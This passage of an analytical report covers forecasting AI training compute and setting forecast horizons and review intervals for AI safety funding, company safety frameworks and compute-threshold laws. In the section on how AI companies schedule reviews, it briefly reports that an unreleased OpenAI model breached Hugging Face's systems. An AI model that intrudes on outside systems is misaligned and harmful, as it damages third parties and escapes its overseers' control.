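OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI treats it and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers, because including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Including both lowers the estimate of growth since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Over six years, this decision about two models changes the projection by a factor of four.

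Epoch also found signs of a real slowdown around 2018. One possible reason is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale them up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

A simple cost calculation could have exposed the problem much sooner. Two months after OpenAI published its trend, Carey (2018) argued on the AI Impacts site that training runs growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, 11.5-fold annual growth in compute raises costs about eightfold a year. At that rate, if a training run cost $10 million in 2018, its 2022 equivalent would have cost about $45 billion.

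Epoch AI tested its growth rates for training compute by starting from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and projecting forward to December 2023. Growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took 5 × 10²⁵. But this was an easy test, because the data behind the rates included Gemini Ultra. With only the data available when GPT-3 appeared, Epoch would have used a rate between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year. Those rates give 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a roughly 15-fold range that includes the Gemini Ultra estimate.

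A fairer test uses a model released after Epoch AI published its 2024 estimates. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from Gemini Ultra, it would reach 4.5–6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

In September 2026, Epoch's public summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although the trend would have reached roughly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. This is weak evidence that growth had slowed, because developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their compute. The summary may also have been out of date, since its figure for the largest data centre matched one from March.

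### Building up from supply

The compute in a training run is a product of four things:

C = N × F × u × T

Here N is the number of chips, F is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that capacity the run uses, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of past growth to the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer runs.

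In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated how large a training run each of the main constraints would allow by 2030. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which is also the size the largest runs would reach if they quadrupled every year from 2024 to 2030.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
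| Power across linked US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in processing and communication | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs about 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

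To see whether one developer could get that much, Epoch projected that US data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW in 2024 to about 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of this and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run could use 8 GW.

A modest error in forecasting total demand for data centres causes a large error in forecasting training compute, because the 30 GW left for AI is the difference between two much larger numbers. If data centres grow by 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 GW remains for AI, and the largest run could use 3 GW. At 20%, about 59 GW remains, and the largest run could use 15 GW.

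Chip supply looked less restrictive, allowing a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the central projection, more than four times the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹. A run of the headline size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents (chip capacity measured in H100s). Epoch AI expected manufacturers to raise chip production by 30–100% a year. The main obstacles were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins this memory to the processor.

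The data limit follows from a short formula. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes about six operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Under a common rule for using compute efficiently, the number of tokens D should be 20 times the number of parameters. Training compute is then

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D².

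Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Images and video could supply the rest, but Epoch was unsure how much they would help with reasoning. Developers could also use AI models to generate data, but this might double the compute needed.

Delays limit training compute because a model has to finish one batch of data before it can start the next, and each batch takes longer as the model gets bigger. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they help very little. The limit on compute is well above 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so it hardly matters for a forecast to 2030.

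Epoch left open whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Five more years of 2.4-fold annual growth would bring the cost of a run to about $40 billion in mid-2030, with a range of $16 billion to $140 billion across the interval. Cottier and colleagues count only part of the chips' lifetime toward the cost of a run, so the developer would have to raise much more to buy the cluster.

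### Progress towards the 2030 projection

To reach the target, the largest run would have to grow 400-fold from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to do so by the start of 2030, or 3.3-fold a year to do so by mid-2030. Both rates are below the past trend. But if 5 × 10²⁶ is still the true record at the end of 2026, reaching the target by mid-2030 would take 5.5-fold growth a year.

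Chip production has kept up with Epoch AI's assumptions. The 2024 projection combined 30–100% annual growth in the number of chips with a 44% annual improvement in each chip, which together imply annual growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold. Epoch now estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Capacity would grow about 100-fold in five years and the run 400-fold, so a 2030 run would have to use a larger share of the world's chips, use them for longer, or both, for a combined increase of about fourfold. There is room to increase the share. The largest data centre in early 2025 held about 200,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million about a year later. However, Epoch AI thinks that developers are unlikely to let runs go far beyond a year. Without longer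 runs, the 4.8-fold annual growth in training compute since 2020 would have been about 2.8-fold, which is too slow for a 400-fold increase in five years.

AI's power use seems to have grown faster than Epoch AI projected in 2024. The chips in Epoch's count would draw over 10 GW by themselves, or about 24 GW with other equipment added in the same proportion as for the H100. If half of that is in the US, American AI data centres had about 12 GW at the start of 2026, compared with the 6.5 GW that the projection implied. This conversion is rough, but it gives no sign that an electricity shortage has held AI below the projected path.

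It is less certain that a company would give one run so much of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that companies divide capacity roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the leading company had a third of the 30 GW and gave a third of that to one run, the run would get 3.3 GW, little more than half of what it needs. A company could temporarily give a run more by training on new capacity before opening it to customers. But customers are already competing for that capacity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarizes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

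### Supply over the next two years

Data centres take so long to build that analysts can see much of 2027's capacity before it opens. Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The record for computing capacity at a single site grew 3.3-fold a year between August 2024 and June 2026. The table compares this trend with the construction schedule, in millions of H100-equivalents.

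| Date | Largest site on the schedule | Capacity on the schedule | Capacity on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| July 2027 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 | 5.3 |

If the schedule is right, extending the trend to mid-2027 gives a figure 2.6 times too high. A forecaster who looked only at past records would not predict this pause.

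Epoch expects its estimate of a record site's capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and its opening date to be within three months. At the 95% level, the factor would be about 1.5. METR's 95% intervals for the task time horizons of models it has already tested are often wider, at a factor of two in each direction. Estimates for sites still under construction are less reliable, and their errors are mostly in one direction because builders are more likely to finish late than early. If Hyperion and another large site, Cedar Rapids, each opened six months late, the record would stay at about 2 million H100-equivalents until May 2028.

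Compute supply gets harder to predict as the forecast horizon approaches the time it takes to build. According to Epoch AI, developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new power sources wait an average of five years for a grid connection in the US, and transmission lines typically take about ten. A forecaster in 2026 can therefore name most of the sites that might hold the record in early 2028, but for 2030 has to guess at decisions that companies have not yet made.

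The choice of estimation window also matters less for supply than for capability. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports a January 2026 estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year, based on chip sales since 2022. By October, Epoch AI was reporting 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024, a window that excludes the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. Over three years, the earlier rate gives 36-fold growth and the later one 16-fold, which differ by a factor of 2.3. For capability, METR's longest and shortest windows gave three-year forecasts that differed by a factor of about 110.

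Financing problems could still make these forecasts wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending above cash flow depends on savings or outside money, and investors can change their minds much faster than companies can build data centers. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth could depart from its trend, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research.

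AI developers' spending is growing too fast to extrapolate far. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. Its revenue, or its investors' willingness to fund losses, would have to grow almost as fast. Carey applied the same kind of check to OpenAI's trend in 2018.

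### Good compute forecasts, bad capability forecasts

Someone who had correctly predicted GPT-5's training compute would probably have underestimated its capabilities. Each earlier GPT generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP on that pattern for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. But OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

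Epoch AI explains this by a change in post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found new ways to train models to reason, which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch gives the example of a hypothetical model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training could perform equally well after the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

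OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks this would have taken more experiments and specialised training data than OpenAI had time for under competitive pressure. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose by about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who tracked only final training runs would have missed this growth and seen compute fall between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The difference between final-run compute and total research compute also matters for laws that regulate models above a certain amount of training compute.

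The gap between compute and capability appeared in more than one model. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, had a task time horizon of 110 minutes, about 20 times GPT-4's on the same tasks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) had already found large efficiency gains in image recognition between 2012 and 2019.

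Compute forecasts also miss what developers do with a model after training it. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An AI's effect on the world may depend partly on how many copies can work at once, and a forecast based on chips alone would have underestimated that capacity by almost half.

The error could also go the other way. Epoch cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it catches up in eight months, and after that developers can sustain the growth only by multiplying their total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but Epoch's public summary that month gave no figure for it, so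 the prediction has not been scored.

Developers now have the hardware to increase training compute suddenly. At Epoch's ratio of 20 million H100-equivalents for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run, a site the size of Colossus 2 could support a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times Grok 4's. A forecaster who concluded from GPT-5 that training compute no longer matters would be poorly prepared for a model trained at that scale.

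## Choosing a horizon and review interval for safety decisions

The horizon a safety forecast needs depends on how long the safety measure takes to work and when decision-makers can next change it. A team that tests AI models can start a new round of tests within weeks, but a government may not revisit a law for years. The government therefore needs a much longer forecast, while the testers benefit much more from frequent updates.

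### The lead-time rule

Suppose a funder meets today, will meet again in R months, and is considering a measure with a lead time of L months. If the funder starts now, the measure takes effect after L months. If the funder waits for the next meeting, it takes effect after L + R months. Today's decision matters for a danger that arrives between those two dates. If the danger arrives sooner, the measure is too late either way, and if it arrives later, the funder can still decide at the next meeting. The forecast therefore has to reach at least

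h = L + R

months ahead. This is a minimum, because the funder also has to judge how long the measure will stay useful once it is in place.

To apply the rule, the funder needs to estimate p, the chance that the danger arrives between L and L + R months from now. Let B be the value of having the measure ready and C the amount the funder saves by waiting. Starting today is worthwhile if pB > C. If waiting saves €1m and the measure would prevent €20m of harm, starting today is worthwhile if p is above 5%. A median date is a poor guide to p, since a forecaster whose median is eight years away could still put more than 5% on a particular year much sooner.

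The table applies the rule to four kinds of measure. The lead times and review intervals are illustrative, though the lead time for a law is realistic. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties for general-purpose models took effect over four years later, in August 2025. The last two columns show how much a metric of AI capability would grow over the shortest adequate horizon.

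| Measure | Lead time | Review interval | Shortest adequate horizon | Growth with a 4-month doubling time | Growth with a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 1 month | 3 months | 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Research grant | 18 months | 6 months | 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| Training programme for researchers | 3 years | 1 year | 4 years | 4,100-fold | 120-fold |
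| Law | 4 years | 2 years | 6 years | 260,000-fold | 1,200-fold |

An evaluator can choose tasks that will still be hard enough under either doubling time. Lawmakers can't base a law on a predicted level of capability six years away, because the two predictions differ by a factor of about 200. They need a law that is adjustable or would work reasonably well across that range.

Reviewing more often shortens the horizon by a much larger proportion for the evaluation than for the law. Moving from quarterly to monthly reviews would cut the evaluator's horizon from four months to two, while moving from two-yearly to annual reviews would cut the lawmakers' horizon only from six years to five. For slow measures, shortening the lead time is usually better, for example by drafting a bill before it is needed or by training people who already have most of the skills.

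A review is useful only if it can change the decision. ARIA's director had already revised his forecast while selection for the £18m grant continued, so the interval that mattered was the time until someone considered stopping the selection.

### How much changes between reviews

If a quantity doubles every d months and reviews are R months apart, it grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) between reviews. With a four-month doubling time, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 2.8 in six and 8 in twelve. With a seven-month doubling time, the factors are about 1.3, 1.8 and 3.3. An organisation that found annual reviews sufficient at the slower rate would need to review about every seven months at the faster rate to keep growth between reviews the same.

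The same arithmetic gives the level at which to start preparing. If a measure has to be ready by the time capability reaches M, the decision-maker should start when capability reaches

alert level = M / 2^((L + R)/d).

Suppose a regulator wants a safeguard in place before AI reaches a task time horizon of one working month (167 hours). The safeguard takes six months to set up, and the regulator reviews the evidence every three months, so it needs nine months' warning. That means starting when the horizon reaches about 35 hours if it doubles every four months, or about 68 hours if it doubles every seven. Recent models reportedly have a horizon of about 40 hours, so the regulator should already have started if the faster rate is right, but could wait if the slower one is. If starting early would do much less harm than starting late, it makes sense to use the faster rate.

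Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers are concrete, but an agency that waits for them before starting a one-year project would be late. At the recently reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the task time horizon would be ten times the trigger level by the time the project ended.

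They also advise timing action according to the evidence in each field. Safety measures should follow changes in capability, while workforce policy can respond to observed job losses and productivity. The advice on jobs works for measures with short lead times, such as extra unemployment benefit, but much less well for retraining colleges, which a government would have to start building before the job losses appeared.

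### Planning ahead and committing to the first step

Manufacturers have long had to plan for demand they can't predict well. In rolling-horizon planning, a factory manager might forecast demand for the next twelve months and plan production for all twelve, but carry out only the first month of the plan. A month later, the manager updates the forecast, extends it by one month and plans again.

Sethi and Sorger's *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making* explains rolling horizons by the cost of forecasting. In its model, a manager decides each period how much information about the future to buy, and then how much to produce. Distant forecasts are more expensive, less reliable or both, so the manager usually does best to buy information about the near future and buy more later. Sethi and Sorger expect the best number of periods to forecast to stay the same if conditions do. But AI's doubling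 time has changed, so a funder needs to reconsider the forecast horizon from time to time as well as the forecast.

For an AI safety funder, rolling-horizon planning could mean drafting a three-year plan every six months and committing money only for the next six months. This is easy for evaluations but hard for doctoral scholarships, because a funder can't sensibly offer a student only six months of funding for a four-year degree. The initial commitment in each plan therefore has to include everything the funder can't reasonably undo later.

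Earlier work that Sethi and Sorger review gives some support for the practice. Baker's 1977 simulations suggested that rolling plans are quite efficient, with exceptions. McClain and Thomas found that a good assumption about the end of the plan can help more than forecasts for additional periods. For example, a safety funder who plans two years ahead and assigns no value to what exists at the end of the plan will never train a researcher who takes three years to become useful. Assigning a sensible value to partly trained researchers would correct this without a forecast for the third year.

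Replanning can also do more harm than good. Production planners call it "nervousness" when frequent small changes to a master schedule cause large changes in the detailed plans underneath it. In AI safety, a small change in a forecast date could lead a funder to cancel a project whose staff have already moved cities, and some of those small changes will be noise. Factories limit this problem by freezing the nearest part of the schedule or by including the cost of a change when they compare plans. A funder could do both, guaranteeing grants for the next year and changing later plans only when the expected gain outweighs the disruption.

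### When distant forecasts stop mattering

In many planning problems, nothing that happens after a certain point in the future can change the best decision today. Operations researchers call this point a "forecast horizon", but this report has used that term differently, so "cut-off" is clearer here. *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons* (Bes and Sethi, 1988) developed a general theory of when a cut-off exists if planners discount the future, and of how to calculate it.

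A simple version shows why discounting helps. Suppose a funder has to choose between projects A and B. Each year is worth only β times as much as the year before, where β is less than 1, and the choice can make a difference of at most M in any one year, before discounting. Everything after the first H years can then change the comparison by at most

M × β^H / (1 − β).

Suppose options A and B differ in value by at most M in any year, and future value is discounted by a factor of β per year. The years after the first H can then change the comparison by at most β^H × M/(1 − β). If A is ahead by more than this after H years, no forecast of later years can make B the better choice. With M = 10, β = 0.9 and a lead of 20 for A, the cut-off is 16 years. Lowering β to 0.7 reduces it to two years.

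The discount factor β can reflect how much the funder cares about the future, or the chance that today's choice still makes a difference a year later. If a set of model tests has a 30% chance of becoming obsolete each year, β is 0.7 and a two-year forecast may be enough. A secure building that will probably be useful for decades needs a longer forecast.

The argument fails if the future is not discounted or if the stakes are unlimited. Very large but finite stakes only delay the cut-off. With β = 0.9, making M a thousand times larger delays it by about 66 years. The argument is still of little help for decisions that might affect human extinction, because 66 years is already far beyond any useful AI forecast and many people reject discounting future lives. Even small distant effects can also matter if neither A nor B is clearly better.

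Forecasters can stop before the cut-off if further information costs too much. In Kleindorfer and Kunreuther's *Stochastic Horizons for the Aggregate Planning Problem*, as Sethi and Sorger describe it, the planner stops when anything beyond that point would affect the first decision by less than the cost of forecasting one more period. A team choosing next month's test tasks would stop quite early under this rule.

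Most of the evidence comes from problems much simpler than AI safety. *Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* (Chand, Hsu and Sethi, 2002) classified more than 200 papers, most of them about inventories, production, capacity, machine replacement and warehouses. A warehouse manager usually has a long record of demand and can recover from a bad month. The reasoning in these papers also applies to AI safety, but the specific horizons they calculate do not.

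### A budget for slow and fast work

Suppose a funder has €5m to spend this year and €5m next year, and unspent money cannot be carried over. A dangerous capability will arrive in either two years or five, with equal probability. A fast programme of tests takes one year to produce results and is useful only if the capability arrives in two years, because the tests will be out of date by year five. A slow programme of basic research takes four years, so it is useful only if the capability arrives in five.

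The useful programme produces a benefit of 4√x if the funder has put €x million into it, so each extra million adds less benefit than the one before. The table compares plans, including some with a review after one year, before the funder commits the second €5m.

| Plan | Benefit if early | Benefit if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All €10m to the fast programme | 12.6 | 0 | 6.3 |
| All €10m to the slow programme | 0 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
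| Equal split fixed for both years | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Review that is right 80% of the time | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Review that is always right | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

In the last two plans, the funder splits the first €5m equally and gives the second €5m to whichever programme the review favours. Splitting the money raises the average by 2.6, from 6.3 to 8.9, and a perfect review adds another 2.1. A review that is right 80% of the time provides about half of that 2.1, so a forecast can help the funder without being very accurate.

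The review has to come early enough for the second payment to produce results in time. A payment made after one year produces results in year two if it goes to the fast programme and in year five if it goes to the slow one, both just in time. If the funder could make the second payment only after 18 months, it would be too late for either programme, however good the new forecast was. If the slow programme took five years instead of four, only the first payment could help it. The best plan would then be to give the first €5m to the slow programme and the second to the fast one, and the review would add nothing.

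A review also protects a funder who is confident about timing, such as one who thinks the capability has an 80% chance of arriving late. Without a review, this funder's best plan puts €9.4m into the slow programme and €0.6m into the fast one, which yields only 3.1 if the capability arrives early. With a perfect review, the funder can put the first €5m into the slow programme and still get 8.9 in the early case by switching the second €5m to the fast one. The average yield rises from 10.4 to 11.9.

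### Spending now or later

The example assumes that unspent money lapses. A foundation can save it, which raises the question of how much to spend each year. If savings earn interest at rate r and the danger has a chance λ of arriving during the year, waiting makes sense only if

(1 + r)(1 − λ)k > 1,

where k is how much more good a euro does next year than this year. This assumes that money is useless once the danger arrives. With 5% interest and λ = 3%, the product is slightly above 1 even if k is 1, so waiting is marginally better. With λ = 15%, next year's money has to do 12% more good to justify waiting. With λ = 50%, it has to do 90% more.

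A funder may learn enough in a year to raise k by 12%, but probably not by 90%. A funder should spend most of the money quickly if they agree with the AI Futures Project that AI may well be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and think safety work must come before that point. A funder who expects AGI in the 2040s has much more reason to save.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay that technical work on an existential risk is better chosen close to the time of the danger, when people know more about it. Early work is better when it changes a field's direction, builds skills or attracts more people, because these effects accumulate. This argument supports training researchers before anyone knows which technical problems they should solve. It weakens as the expected date of the danger gets closer, since they have less time to use their skills.

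Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled the same problem numerically in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most about 3%. The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on the inputs, especially the forecast of when AGI will arrive. Funders who used the model in 2022 would have needed to rerun it after each large change in that forecast.

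### How AI companies schedule their reviews

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests (Anthropic, 2026). With a four-month doubling time, the longer interval raises growth between tests from 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold. On that measure, the extension was worthwhile only if rushed tests would have understated the models' abilities by a factor of more than about 1.7. Testers who skip basic prompting techniques could conceivably understate abilities by that much, and Anthropic admitted that some of its earlier tests had lacked such techniques.

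The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* combined the six-month interval with a compute trigger. A model needed comprehensive testing if it had four times the effective compute of the last comprehensively tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. At Epoch's estimate of 10.7-fold growth a year in effective compute, a fourfold increase takes about seven months, so the two conditions would have been met at nearly the same time. If the logarithmic growth rate doubled, the compute trigger would have been reached after three and a half months, without a change to the policy. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a lower trigger, a doubling of effective compute.

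The May 2025 policy also required informal forecasts of how test results might change before the next round of testing. Under the lead-time rule, that horizon was too short, because a safeguard that takes six months to build needs a forecast reaching six months beyond the next round. The policy reduced this problem by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was safely below it.

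The 2026 versions rely on regular reports instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months. The information in a report can be up to 30 days old at publication, so it can be about seven months old when the next one appears. A quantity that doubles every four months would grow 3.4-fold in that time. Between reports, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic deciding that a model could pose significantly greater risks, so the deadline is useful only if Anthropic decides promptly.

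Anthropic will treat its threshold on automated research as met if it observes "or expect[s]" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that AI plausibly explains much of the increase. This lets the company act on a forecast before the data are conclusive. The strong security it recommends at that level could take years to build, and Anthropic had already launched long-range security research projects by April 2026. The policy therefore covers slow measures in a separate roadmap. This is sensible, but Anthropic can change the roadmap's goals, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they are not hard commitments.

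Outside review takes more time, so a careful review of one model can easily come out when people most need to know about the next. In May, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR found the section's evidence inadequate to show that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. The extra months helped METR judge Claude Opus 4.6, but METR also added an early version of the more capable Mythos to its tracker in May.

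Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the lead-time rule. It sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment. If progress speeds up, DeepMind may test more often or adjust the thresholds. However, the framework describes the thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. If a capability doubles every four months and assessments are six months apart, the alert threshold should be about a third of the critical level. If the safeguards take another six months to put in place, it should be an eighth.

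DeepMind also says it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches a critical level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Waiting is reasonable for a filter that engineers can install in a week, but not for a secure data centre. The framework requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with some exceptions for small trials. By then, employees may have been using the model for months, though DeepMind says it also manages risk throughout development. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the research organisation GovAI, says the framework doesn't specify when outside experts will take part. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether the alert thresholds leave enough time.

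DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, and it has published four versions in 23 months, about one every eight months. OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025 and announced a rewrite 16 months later, which is long enough for 16-fold growth at a four-month doubling time. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A review prompted by an incident can still improve the rules, but it can't prevent that incident.

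### Laws and international reports

Laws usually take longer to make than company policies, so legislators need a way to update the details without passing a new law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change that number through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can use either power much faster than legislators could pass a new law.

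California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's main definitions. The legislature would then have to pass any changes. If it passed a new definition within the year and that definition took effect the following January, the lead time would be one year and the horizon for each recommendation would be two. If the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, they would grow 16- to 25-fold over those two years.

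An annual review can't settle whether to raise or lower these thresholds until lawmakers decide if they want to cover the leading developers or every developer whose models reach a dangerous level. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is already 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. To keep covering only the few largest models, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold about as fast as the largest training runs grow. To keep covering a given level of capability, they would have to cut it by about two-thirds each year, because algorithms become roughly three times as efficient annually by Epoch's estimate. At that rate, a model trained just below a fixed threshold two years from now could have nine times as much effective compute as one trained there today.

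The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 countries, can be updated faster because it changes no rules. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025. At a four-month doubling time, growth is 9.5-fold over the 13 months between editions and about 4.8-fold over the nine months to the first update. The updates covered selected topics, so the authors could respond to new evidence without reviewing the whole field again.

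### Stable rules and changeable numbers

A rule that changes often is less useful to people who must plan around it. Developers prepare large training runs months in advance and need to know which duties will apply. Employees, customers and governments also make decisions based on a company's promises. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic's February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Anthropic's main reason for the change was that stopping alone while less careful competitors continued might make the world less safe. Even if Anthropic is right, people have less reason to rely on its next commitment.

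Anthropic's first policy lasted almost 13 months. In 2026 it published five versions between late February and early July, an average of about five weeks apart. Many of the later changes were clarifications or added oversight, so the substance changed less than the number of versions suggests. Anyone relying on the policy still had to read each version to check whether the substance had changed.

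Legislators and companies can reduce this problem by giving notice of changes, though the notice period adds to the lead time. A regulator needs a forecast reaching at least 15 months ahead whether it reviews a threshold every quarter and gives a year's notice, or reviews it every year and gives three months' notice. With quarterly reviews, the threshold could change up to four times a year instead of once, but developers would have nine more months to prepare for each change. For a company already planning its next training run, the longer notice is probably worth the extra changes.

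Neither arrangement can deal with a sudden danger within weeks. A regulator also needs an emergency power that requires a high bar, such as strong evidence that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It could then require extra safeguards for a limited period while keeping the ordinary threshold in place until the next review. Developers would lose some certainty, but they would know in advance what kind of evidence could trigger emergency action and how long that action could last.

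Forecasts can change more often than any of these rules. If a company has promised certain safeguards at a given capability level, a new forecast changes when it has to start building them, but the promise can stay the same. The company could update that start date every month without asking anyone outside the company to adapt. It would need to change the promise only if it learned that the safeguards were wrong for that level, or that the level was set too high or too low.
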